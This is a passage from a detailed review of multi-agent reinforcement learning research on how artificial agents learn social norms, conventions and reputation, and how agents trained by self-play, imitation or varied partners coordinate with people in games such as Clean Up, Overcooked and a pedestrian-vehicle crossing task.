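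The growth rule gives a rough estimate of the damage, ignoring the time and points that agents lose to planting and punishment. An all-blue field earns the group two-thirds of what an all-red or all-green field would, but nearly twice as much as an even mix in which every agent finds its favourite berries. A bad norm can thus be much better than no norm. It can also be hard to escape, because the first agent to plant red looks like an offender, even though an all-red field would earn half the agents twice as much per berry and the other half the same.

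In one run of Allelopathic Harvest, no norm lasted, and the agents eventually went back to free riding entirely. The method also relies on the designers stopping the classifiers' training after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When the classifiers kept learning in Clean Up, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell.

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that once a norm has made grey agents rare, the classifier gets few examples of them being punished and may forget that the group disapproves of them, much as retaliation can disappear from the policies of agents in the coin game when it goes unused. The other is that agents which have just begun to cooperate still receive stray hits, from which the classifiers learn to label cooperation as disapproved. Stopping the classifier's training avoids both problems, but the classifier then cannot adapt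 if the group's disapproval shifts to different behaviour.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can only learn norms about conduct that leaves a visible trace. The designers coloured the agents to provide this trace. At first, cooperative agents turned grey and looked like free riders when a field was almost entirely one colour, because there was little left to plant. They learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free riders. The designers then changed the game so that agents in such a field turn grey less often.

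The designers therefore built in the inclination to punish, the visible evidence and the moment when learning stops, but let the agents determine the content of the norm.

### Rules against harmless acts

A norm can also help a group for reasons unrelated to what it forbids. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied such a case in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), this time with hand-written rules. Their simulated RL agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when other agents punished those who ate it, because the punishment came much sooner than the harm.

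In another condition, a second rule forbade a harmless berry. Groups with both rules earned more overall than groups with only the useful rule.

Köster and colleagues explain the result by the extra practice agents got at enforcement. An agent has to learn to recognise an offender, get close and aim, and it can only practise when there are offenders around. If agents ate at random from five kinds of berry, for example, a fifth of them would be offenders with one kind forbidden, and two-fifths with two. Agents learned to comply with a rule only after others had learned to enforce it, so practice at enforcing the pointless rule led to better compliance with the useful one.

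A pointless rule still has drawbacks, because agents give up good food and those that eat it anyway are punished despite harming nobody. Vinitsky and colleagues call the effort of maintaining a norm a deadweight loss, which may not be justified in some applications. In the 2022 simulation, the benefit of practising enforcement outweighed this loss, but the agents began with no ability to enforce anything. A group that already enforces its rules well would have less to gain. A harmful rule, such as one that singled out a minority, would also give enforcers practice.

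### Reputation in agents and people

Groups can also discourage free riding through reputation, without fining anyone. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with RL agents in a game called Clean Up. Researchers had long used the game to simulate cooperation without checking how people play it.

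The researchers put 120 participants into groups of five and paid them according to their scores. Each group played seven rounds of about two minutes with identifiable players and seven with anonymous ones. Half the groups played the identifiable rounds first. In those rounds, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar.

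For the simulation, the researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. An agent's reward was

reward = reward from the game − α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it),

with α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18. An agent whose cleaning score is 2 below the average loses 5.4, and one whose score is 2 above it loses 0.36. The larger penalty represents a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the smaller one a dislike of doing other people's share. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares contributions instead of earnings. Past cleaning loses 3% of its weight at every step, so an agent that stops cleaning loses half its score in about 23 steps. In the anonymous condition, random noise corrupted the agents' information about one another's cleaning.

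When players were identifiable, both people and agents cleaned more and earned more. They also took turns at the river more often and divided it into territories less often. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

However, the effects were much stronger in the agents. The published test statistics can be used to estimate how much of the variation in each measure the switch between conditions explains (partial eta squared).

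| Measure | Change when players are identifiable | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Up | 78% | 39% |
| Group earnings | Up | 87% | 22% |
| Use of territories | Down | 58% | 31% |
| Turn taking | Up | 71% | 9% |

Some gap is to be expected, because people differ from one another in more ways than agents trained by one method do. The games also differed, since apples stopped growing when waste filled 32% of the river in the agents' version and 60% in the people's. But the turn-taking figure suggests that the model reproduces the direction of the human pattern far better than its size.

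The four matches are not equally strong evidence. Agents that lose reward for falling behind the average will clean less reliably when noise hides the average, so the effect on cleaning is close to what the designers put in. The agreement on turn taking and territories is more informative because the reward includes nothing about either. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn taking is easier to learn than keeping to a territory. When a cleaner comes back to the orchard, the apples soon thin out, and the others learn from this when to go and clean. An agent wandering at random is unlikely to stay within one small patch of river long enough to discover the benefits of a territory. They offer a similar but more tentative explanation for people, whose experience of video games may lead them to explore the whole map.

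The experiment does not establish why identifiable people cooperated, because it changed both the players' colours and the display of everyone's contributions. Players in both conditions could also spend 4 points to fine someone 40, and different colours make it easier to fine the right person. Fear of fines, as well as concern for reputation, may therefore have led people to cooperate.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that the model had accurately predicted the human patterns. In the 2025 account, Hughes and colleagues say only that reputation could explain these patterns. They accept that other mechanisms might also reproduce them, and do not claim that reputation necessarily underlies the human cooperation they observed. But they argue that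 rival models, including inequity aversion and the reward for influence, would not predict the effect of anonymity, because those mechanisms do not depend on knowing who did what.

The reputation model also builds in the norm. Every agent receives a measure of cleaning and an incentive based on it, so the group never has to learn that cleaning is the behaviour that matters. The classifier agent does learn which behaviour matters, and Hughes and colleagues suggest combining it with competition between groups, so that groups with useless or harmful norms would lose out.

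### A learner that chooses the rules

A learner can also decide what earns a good reputation. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) gives preliminary results from a simulation of 100 agents. The agents meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the recipient gains 10. A rule then labels the donor good or bad, depending on whether it helped and on the recipient's own label. The four possible situations and two labels make 16 possible rules, two of which are well known.

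| What the donor does | Image Score | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |

Under Image Score, a donor that refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation loses its own good reputation, so each agent would rather leave it to others to discipline bad recipients this way. Punishment has the same weakness. Stern Judging instead gives the donor a good reputation for refusing.

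Each agent always helps, never helps or helps only recipients with a good label. At each step, one agent may copy another's strategy, and is more likely to do so if that strategy earns more. The learner, which does not play, observes some of the interactions, chooses the rule that everyone will use next, and receives a reward equal to the resulting level of cooperation.

The RL learner has to infer which strategies are common from actions alone. A donor that helps a recipient with a good reputation, for example, might help everybody or only recipients with good reputations. With one observation per step, the learner achieved about as much cooperation as a planner that chose rules at random. Cooperation generally rose with more observations, up to 1,000 per step, though not steadily. Even with 1,000, the learner did worse than a planner that picked a good rule at the outset and never changed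 it.

More observations did not improve results when the population consisted mainly of agents that always helped and agents that never did. Neither kind considers reputations, so changing the rule has little effect. Training also went better when the learner could practise on many copies of the population at once, which is impossible in a real society.

These results give little reason to replace a known good rule with a learner, at least while the game stays the same. A learner might be more useful where conditions change or nobody knows which rule is good. Using a language model as the judge also has problems. Pires and colleagues cite *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* as evidence that different models judge by different norms, many of which are inconsistent and cannot support cooperation.

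### Nudging by example

An agent can also try to change a group's behaviour while playing in the group. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning nudges for conditional cooperation*, trained an RL agent to play a public goods game with three simulated conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others have contributed more. The multiplier is again 1.6, and each of the four players receives one token per round for 25 rounds. The agent doesn't send messages or tell players what the others do, so it can influence them only through its own contributions. Its reward depends on what they contribute, not on what it earns.

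The conditional cooperators follow a formula from psychology. Each becomes more inclined to repeat what it did if it earns more than a target of 1 token, and less inclined if it earns less. A player who contributes a whole token earns 0.4 times the total in the fund, so it reaches the target if the other three contribute at least 1.5 tokens between them. If the agent contributes 1 of those, the other two need to add only 0.5.

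The agent learned to contribute heavily for about seven rounds and then cut back. The others began to contribute more around the tenth round, and by then they could sustain one another's contributions. In 10,000 games simulated in 2024, total contributions averaged 40.0 tokens, compared with 37.0 when a fourth conditional cooperator took the agent's place. A second agent, whose reward was the share of the others' contributions above half a token, averaged a similar 40.3.

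An increase of 8 or 9% is modest, and the comparison does not show that RL was necessary. Kulkarni and Brunswicker did not test a scripted player that gave everything for seven rounds, which might have done as well. They point out that all three simulated players were of the same type, whereas real groups include committed free riders and people who always contribute.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe the agent as establishing a social norm, but this is open to question because the simulated players respond to their own earnings and neither approve nor disapprove of anything. A player that keeps its token while the other three contribute everything earns 2.2, well above its target, so the others' generosity also encourages it to continue free riding. People who care about what others expect of them might respond differently to the same generous start.

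### Conventions among language models

In 2025, Ashery and colleagues showed that populations of language-model agents can settle on a shared pattern without further training. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, two randomly selected agents in each round independently choose a word from a short list. They receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. The agents' choices change because their prompts include a record of earlier rounds. Although the agents only meet in pairs, the whole population comes to use the same word.

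The shared word is a convention rather than a social norm, because no agent gains by departing from it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether untrained language models could sustain a norm that requires them to give something up.

It does resemble the blue berries in that the population can agree on a word that its members are individually unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this effect collective bias. A developer who tested each agent alone could therefore miss the convention that the agents would adopt together. Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority of agents, which kept using a different word whatever the others did, could get the rest of the population to adopt it.

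## Learning the norms people already follow

The simulated agents described so far developed their conventions and norms together. An agent that joins people finds conventions already in place, and it can learn the wrong ones by training with copies of itself.

This weakness is easy to miss because self-play works well in competitive games such as Go. When one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a strategy on which self-play has fully settled, and an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that it expects to earn 3 points, but it earns 7 because the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, the agent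 chooses a move that would earn 8 points if the human made the best reply, but it earns 1 because the human replies badly.

The human doesn't have to make a mistake, since the agent may have learned to drive on the other side of the road.

### Which side of the road

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) simulates this problem with ten RL agents driving around a grid. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and -5 for hitting another agent, and sees only its immediate surroundings. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with, but badly when placed among nine agents from a run that had settled on the other side. If the two sides are equally likely, an agent trained by self-play learns the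 local convention only half the time, and longer training does not improve the odds.

The odds are far worse for language. In another of their games, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so two pairs that train separately will almost never share a code.

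Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) adds a few records of how the group behaves. Each record consists of a situation and the action that a member of the group took in it. During self-play, every simulated agent learns to maximise

expected return + λ × (sum of ln π(a | s) over the records),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s, and λ sets the weight of the records (1 in these experiments). If a recorded driver kept right and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.1, the record contributes −2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it contributes only −0.1.

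A few records can be enough because they only have to determine which of the workable patterns the agents learn. Suppose two copies of an agent each start by keeping right 45% of the time. Keeping left then succeeds slightly more often, so both copies learn to keep left through self-play. If the records raise the 45% to 55%, they learn to keep right instead, and they learn everything else about driving from the reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simplified learning rule, in games where conforming is more rewarding the more one's partner conforms. In such games, starting from the recorded actions never makes self-play less likely to reach the group's convention, and some records make it more likely.

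The extra term can also create stable outcomes that the game does not have. Suppose that five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are that all five choose A or all five choose B. If the records force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B while that agent stays on A. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids this problem, although a constant λ caused no trouble in the experiments.

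In the traffic game, 20 records, two for each driver, were enough for an OSP agent to fit in with its new group. Behavioural cloning with the same records did not teach an agent to drive. In the language game, cloning worked for the speaker, which has only three things to name, but failed badly for the listener, which must navigate to the landmark.

Records can even lead to a better convention than self-play would find. In a hunting game, two agents can each pick plants worth 1, or step on a stag at the same moment and earn 5 each. An agent that steps on the stag alone earns nothing. Early in training the partner rarely arrives in time, so agents learn to stick to plants. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, but OSP agents with a moderate number of records from hunters often learned to hunt.

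These 2018 simulations used only artificial agents, both as partners and as the source of the records, so the results show how little data the method needs when a group behaves consistently, but not how well it works with people. OSP also assumes that the group has settled on a stable pattern that no member gains by abandoning. It does not address social dilemmas, and people who are still learning a task may not have settled on a pattern.

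### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues wanted a method that would also work with people who play imperfectly. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has since become a standard test of cooperation between people and RL agents. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Both receive 20 points per soup, so neither has an incentive to free ride. The difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. In one of the five kitchens, a ring-shaped corridor, the cooks can both go clockwise or both anticlockwise, much as drivers can keep left or right.

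The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used behavioural cloning on half of the recordings to build a virtual player, and trained an RL agent to cook with it. They used the other half to build a separate virtual player for testing. Virtual players sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In simulation, agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the test player they struggled to do as well as an agent that simply imitated people.

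In the 2019 test with people, 60 participants each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained with the virtual player than with either the self-play agent or an agent trained in a small artificial population. In the other two, they scored about as well with it as with the better of those two agents. In some cases, people also scored higher with this agent than other people had scored with each other.

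The self-play agents' failures look like mismatched conventions. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and would wait there for soup while the human filled the other. In the ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go in one direction during a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the virtual player used both pots and often adapted to the route the human had chosen.

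People made up for some of these failures by learning an agent's habits and stepping aside, which may explain why the agents differed less when playing with people than in simulation. A cloned virtual player doesn't adapt, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to take advantage of how people adapt.

Carroll and colleagues also considered that training with virtual players might help only because they behave more erratically than self-play agents and so expose the agent to more varied situations, whether or not those resemble human play. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent by self-play in many different kitchens.

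### Variety instead of human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cook with varied partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent with all of them. Separately trained partners can arrive at different conventions, and the unfinished versions stand in for less skilled people.

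In the 2021 test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners and earned 10 cents for every soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups overall than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population or an agent trained with a virtual player. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. Participants also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with a virtual player was barely significant (p = 0.047).

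Variety in the partners' skill seems to have mattered more than variety in their conventions. In simulated games with a test player cloned from human data, an agent trained with all 96 partners helped deliver 10.6 soups per game. The figure fell to 4.7 when the untrained and half-trained partners were left out of training, but only to 8.4 when the agent trained with just four of the original agents at all three skill levels.

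The 2021 result weakens the case for human data but doesn't settle it. The competing agent trained with one virtual player, cloned from half of the five games recorded per kitchen, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96 partners. Training with a varied set of virtual players might have produced a better agent, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with variety. Their own method also used some human data, since tests with a virtual player helped them choose which agents to try with people.

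Artificial partners can also differ from one another without differing in the ways that matter to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. It had no experience of such a person because its training partners had all learned to maximise the same score. In more recent simulations, *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners that do only part of the job. When the partner filled the pot but never started it or served, neither the self-play agent nor the Fictitious Co-Play agent ever started it. The self-play agent instead fetched plates about 22 times per game.

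Several newer agents try to work out what kind of partner they have. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested one that estimates its partner's strategy during the game. When the partner changed halfway through, a version that failed to revise its estimate earned noticeably less in the second half. But in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, an agent trained with the whole population did better than the one that estimates strategies. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent trained with a varied set of imperfect partners had fewer collisions per delivery than any rival agent in games with 40 people.

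Researchers have now also run the test that Carroll and colleagues proposed, and the results partly support the rival explanation. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues trained a single agent by self-play across many kitchens and found that it worked better with new human partners. But training in different surroundings does not completely remove conventions. In a simulated task where two agents must meet at one of two places, an agent trained this way scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own agent when both the partner and the places were new.

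That agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the six agents had trained on human data, so the study shows that an agent can do well without such data, but it doesn't test whether the data would help.

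Mistakes in Overcooked also do little harm. An agent that meets someone coming round the ring the other way loses a few steps and can turn around, so it can discover a person's convention by playing. A driver whose first wrong guess causes a crash cannot learn this way, and neither can a listener faced with 6,840 possible codes. An agent trained with varied partners can learn that both left and right are possible, but it needs evidence about the group to learn which side the group uses.

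### A pedestrian and a vehicle

When a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing, they have only a few seconds to work out who will go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game for two people in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. One player controls the pedestrian and the other the vehicle. Their paths cross at right angles, and they can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 run out. Whoever crosses first earns another 50. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. As with the dropped phone call, each player would prefer the better role, here crossing first, but both prefer either order to a collision.

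The 96 participants played in groups of three. In each round, two faced each other while the third faced a scripted robot, and nobody knew which kind of opponent they had. This produced 3,456 interactions between people, lasting about six seconds each. Yang and colleagues sorted these by the pair's combined score and compared the highest-scoring interactions with the rest. In the highest-scoring ones, one player sped up and crossed while the other held a steady speed. In the lowest-scoring ones that avoided a collision, both players sped up and then braked. The researchers drew three principles from the comparison.

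Outcome predictability means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. A neural network trained on the recorded games looks at the last second of movement and estimates the probabilities of three outcomes: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 if one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Summed over time, the entropy usually stayed below 5.27 in the best interactions.

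Value alignment means that one player presses ahead while the other gives way. Each player has an angle,

θ = arctan(benefit to the other player ÷ benefit to oneself),

which runs from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. Yang and colleagues calculated both benefits from how fast the players were moving and had moved so far. In the best interactions, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A smaller sum indicated that both players were racing, and a larger one that both were holding back.

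However, the sum can be misleading. Players at 20° and 70° add up to 90°, as do two players at 45°. By this formula, a pedestrian and a vehicle could look perfectly aligned even if both approach at their usual speeds and neither gives way.

Advantage awareness means that the player in the better position goes first. A player has an advantage if they start closer to the crossing or move faster, and the vehicle has a further advantage because a collision harms it less. The researchers measured how often the vehicle crossed first under different starting conditions. Who crossed first depended on the starting advantage, and the vehicle was more likely to go first when neither player had one. Unlike the other two principles, this one has no running score, and the agents received it as advice about when to speed up or hold back.

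### From prompts to live games

The main agents in this study were prompted language models, not agents trained by RL. Yang and colleagues gave five models four different prompts. A plain prompt explained the game, a second added an instruction to predict the opponent's next movement, a third included an instruction to fear collisions, and a fourth set out the three principles. Language models respond too slowly for live play, so each model took over from a person at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Each time, it played for two seconds against the recorded opponent, who could not react to it.

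With the plain prompt, four of the five models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people, and the fifth was too cautious. The prompt with the principles brought the risk below the human level for three models, which still went first at least as often. But the same network estimated this risk and produced the entropy figures in that prompt, so the live games are better evidence.

For the live games, the researchers trained small neural networks to copy the decisions that one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under each prompt. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against these networks, believing they might be facing people. The table compares the agent based on the three principles with the other three agents and with the earlier pairs of people.

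| Compared with | Agent's own score | Total score of both players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | About 2.5 times as high | Nearly 4 times as high |
| Prompt to predict the opponent | 9% higher | 51% higher |
| Prompt to fear collisions | 11% higher | 12% higher |
| Pairs of people | 24% higher | 43% higher |

People also scored higher with this agent than with any other, averaging 68 points, so the agent did not gain at their expense.

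The fourfold improvement is over an agent that was given only the rules. Adding only an instruction to fear collisions produced most of the same benefit. The prompt with the principles also supplied running figures for entropy and both players' angles, which the other prompts lacked. All four networks received the same positions and speeds in the live games, but they had learned by copying decisions based on unequal information. Some of the remaining 12% may therefore come from the extra figures rather than from the principles.

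### What imitation leaves out

Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn the principles by copying people. They used behavioural cloning to train four small agents, one on all the human interactions, one on those without a collision, and two on narrower selections of high-scoring ones. They ran 1,000 simulated games for each pairing of agents in each arrangement of roles. None of the four did as well as the agent based on the principles, and the one trained only on the best interactions did worse than the three trained on broader data.

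The researchers argue that an agent that has seen only smooth crossings never learns how to recover from a bad start. This explanation seems plausible, although the narrowest selection was also the smallest, which may also have hurt performance. Bicchieri's point about forbidden actions applies similarly, since a record of people behaving well contains little about what to do when somebody doesn't.

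Yang and colleagues tested one kind of small network on one set of recordings, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Behavioural cloning alone also failed in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, but it worked when RL supplied the driving skill.

A supplementary test did use RL, but only in simulation. Two agents started from a policy cloned from people and trained against a mixture of imitations of people and language models. One maximised a reward based on its own score. The other's reward also included penalties for cumulative entropy above 5.27 and for angles that did not add up to 90°. The estimated collision risk settled at about 0.05 with the penalties, compared with 0.15 without them. In a tournament of ten agents, the RL agent trained with the penalties had the highest own score and the highest total score.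 The other RL agent also scored fairly well but left its opponents worse off.

This supports the idea that the principles can work as a reward, but the agents also differed in other ways. The more successful agent earned an extra reward when the pair's expected total score rose, and its penalty for the risk of collision was twice as large. Either difference could make an agent less aggressive without any knowledge of human norms. Advantage awareness had no reward term of its own, so the agent could learn it only through the rest of the game.

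### Whether these are social norms

Yang and colleagues call the three principles the basis of human social norms, meaning tacit expectations that people share. The stricter definition also requires a group to uphold a norm by approving or punishing conduct. In the crossing game, players didn't know who their opponents were and had no way to reproach them. The only penalty came from the scoring rule, and it applied to both players in a collision, regardless of who had behaved badly. Nobody asked the participants what they expected of each other or what they thought was right.

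The principles came from comparing high-scoring games with low-scoring ones, so they describe how to score well in this game. Two of them would probably turn up in any game of this kind. A pair has to settle the order early to avoid wasting points, and one player has to yield for the other to go first. Calling the yielding player altruistic also reads a motive into a speed. A pedestrian who slows down may care about the driver, or may simply not want to lose 150 points. (The researchers paid participants according to their final ranking, which gave them some reason to want others to score less.)

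Advantage awareness is more plausibly a convention, because either player could go first and both do better if they use the same cue to decide. Yang and colleagues found that this principle mattered little against recorded opponents but improved scores when an agent played a copy of itself, because two identical agents need some difference between them to decide who yields. Starting positions can provide that difference, just as a shared signal helps simulated agents take turns.

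Even so, part of this convention may come from the experiment's scoring, since the vehicle tended to go first and had less to lose from a collision. Many countries require drivers to give way at marked crossings, so an agent that applied the convention on real roads could follow the wrong norm. Swapping the two collision penalties would be a simple way to test the effect of the scoring. If vehicles still went first, players would seem to have brought that expectation with them. If pedestrians began to go first, the scoring would explain the pattern better than any norm.

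## Building simulated people from human data

In the crossing game, researchers copied people to build an agent that could take a person's place. Copies of people are also needed to train a social planner, which doesn't play itself. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used RL to train a planner that recommends who should be linked to whom in groups of 16. Training ran for up to 50 million simulated rounds. Their human participants spent an average of 26.5 minutes on a study with 15 rounds and earned $11.79 each. At that rate, 50 million rounds with people would cost about $630 million and take 168 years if the groups played one after another.

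Researchers therefore record a much smaller number of people, build virtual players from the records, and let the planner practise on those.

### From recorded games to a trained planner

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that begins with a pool of 200 flowers. In each round, a planner offers some of the pool to each of four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and once empty it stays empty. If the planner offers everything, the pool holds steady when players return five-sevenths of what they receive, because 5/7 × 1.4 = 1. Anyone who returns less earns more in that round, which makes the game a social dilemma.

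The researchers first recorded people playing under many different rules. In 303 games, the rule was either random or some mixture of an equal split and a split in proportion to what each player had last returned. They used these games to train a prototype planner and recorded another 234 games under that planner. The variety matters because a network trained only on equal splits would have no examples of how people react when others receive more.

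They then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next, to predict each person's next choice. It takes in nine numbers: the four offers, the four amounts returned in the previous round, and the size of the pool. It divides the share a player might return into ten bands and gives each band a probability. Training raises the probability of the band the person chose. With four players and 40 rounds per game, the 537 games supply about 86,000 choices.

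Next, copies of the network play one another, so each copy responds to what the other copies have done rather than to a real group's history. Koster and colleagues selected four versions of the network that produced a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low surplus under random allocation. These may not be the versions that best predict individual people.

The researchers trained the planner by RL on groups drawn from these four versions. Its reward was the total the virtual players kept over 40 rounds. The researchers then froze the planner, tested it on new people, and added the new games to their records to retrain both the virtual players and the planner.

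The 2022 study by Koster and colleagues had followed much the same steps for the coin game, with records from about 4,000 pilot participants. That planner's reward was votes, so the virtual players also had to vote. Their probability of choosing rule A over rule B was

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is how much more a player received from the fund under A, added over ten rounds and measured in multiples of the player's starting coins. If A paid a player with 10 starting coins an extra 10 coins over the whole game, d would be 1 and the player would vote for A about 80% of the time.

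The researchers checked those virtual players against the contributions of 384 new people. According to *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the study, some of these people had combinations of starting coins absent from the training records. But the researchers also used this check to choose the network's settings, so it was not a fully independent test.

### How closely the virtual players matched people

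In 2025, Koster and colleagues compared simulated and human games on four outcomes: surplus, inequality, the average number of players still receiving offers, and the round in which the pool ran out. Their first experiment made this comparison for the trained planner and three hand-written rules, with 40 new human groups under each. The human and simulated results overlapped closely on all four outcomes, but the researchers show this only in plots and do not quantify the error.

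Comparing whole games is a demanding test because errors can build up over 40 rounds. Surplus alone could match even if the simulation were wrong about individuals, since one virtual player that returns too much can cancel out another that returns too little. Measuring inequality and active players as well makes such errors less likely to go unnoticed.

A second experiment tested a rule that was absent from the training records. After studying their planner, the researchers wrote a simple rule that splits the pool more equally when it is nearly full. They tried about a hundred versions on the virtual players and kept the one with the highest surplus. The simulations predicted that it would do about as well as the planner, and when people played, the surpluses under the two did not reliably differ. Both produced a higher surplus than a proportional split and kept more players active. The predictions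 held even though people in this experiment also read a description of the planner's strategy or aim, which the virtual players could not take into account.

The new rule was partly familiar, though. The records covered fixed mixtures from equal to proportional, and the new rule moves between them as the pool changes. Its success shows that the virtual players could handle a new sequence of familiar kinds of offer, which is much narrower than the ability to evaluate "any new mechanism" that the researchers suggested such a model could have in theory.

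Some of the simulated predictions also went beyond anything tested with people. Games under the planner were predicted to last 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under a proportional split and 32 under an equal one, but the human games stopped at 40. The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), also reports simulations with different growth rates and pool sizes, and cautions that these depend on the virtual players' ability to generalise. The caution is warranted because the growth rate never varied in the records and is not among the network's nine inputs.

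The second experiment added 453 groups, for a total of 990 games. The researchers used these to train larger networks, kept eight virtual players instead of four, and trained a second planner. In a test with 80 human groups per rule, the second planner earned a higher surplus than the simple rule but left more inequality, roughly as simulations with the virtual players had predicted. The first planner had not beaten the simple rule on surplus, but this contrast doesn't establish that the extra data helped, because the later test had twice as many groups and could detect a smaller difference. The researchers never tested the two planners against each other.

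The records cover only people in the UK and the USA who were playing the game for the first time, and they exclude games in which somebody dropped out. When new groups played three games in a row, their surplus rose from the first game to the third under the second planner and fell under a proportional split. Virtual players trained on single games cannot be expected to predict how people learn from one game to the next.

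### People reduced to a formula

McKee and colleagues' simulated players were much simpler. In their game, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours in the network or defects. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. After the first round, each simulated player cooperates with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × (number of neighbours) + β₂ × (number who cooperate) + β₃ × (share who cooperate) + θ.

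All players have the same four β values, while θ is a random disposition that makes some more cooperative than others. When z is 0, a player cooperates half the time. If more neighbours begin to cooperate and z rises to 1, the player cooperates 73% of the time. Four other probabilities determine whether a player accepts the planner's advice, depending on whether the advice is to make or break a link and whether the other person cooperated last time.

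| | Koster and colleagues, 2025 | McKee and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a person | Recurrent neural network | Formula with a few fitted numbers |
| Human data | 537 games in groups of 4 | 35 games in groups of 16 |
| What a player responds to | The game so far | The current neighbourhood |
| Source of differences between players | Four versions of the network | A random disposition for each player |

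The researchers fitted the formula to data from 560 people, whose links were either fixed or changed by random or scripted recommendations. A formula like this needs little data and is easy to inspect, but it leaves out anything its designers did not think to include. For example, a simulated player whose neighbour has defected five times in a row reacts as if that neighbour had defected only once.

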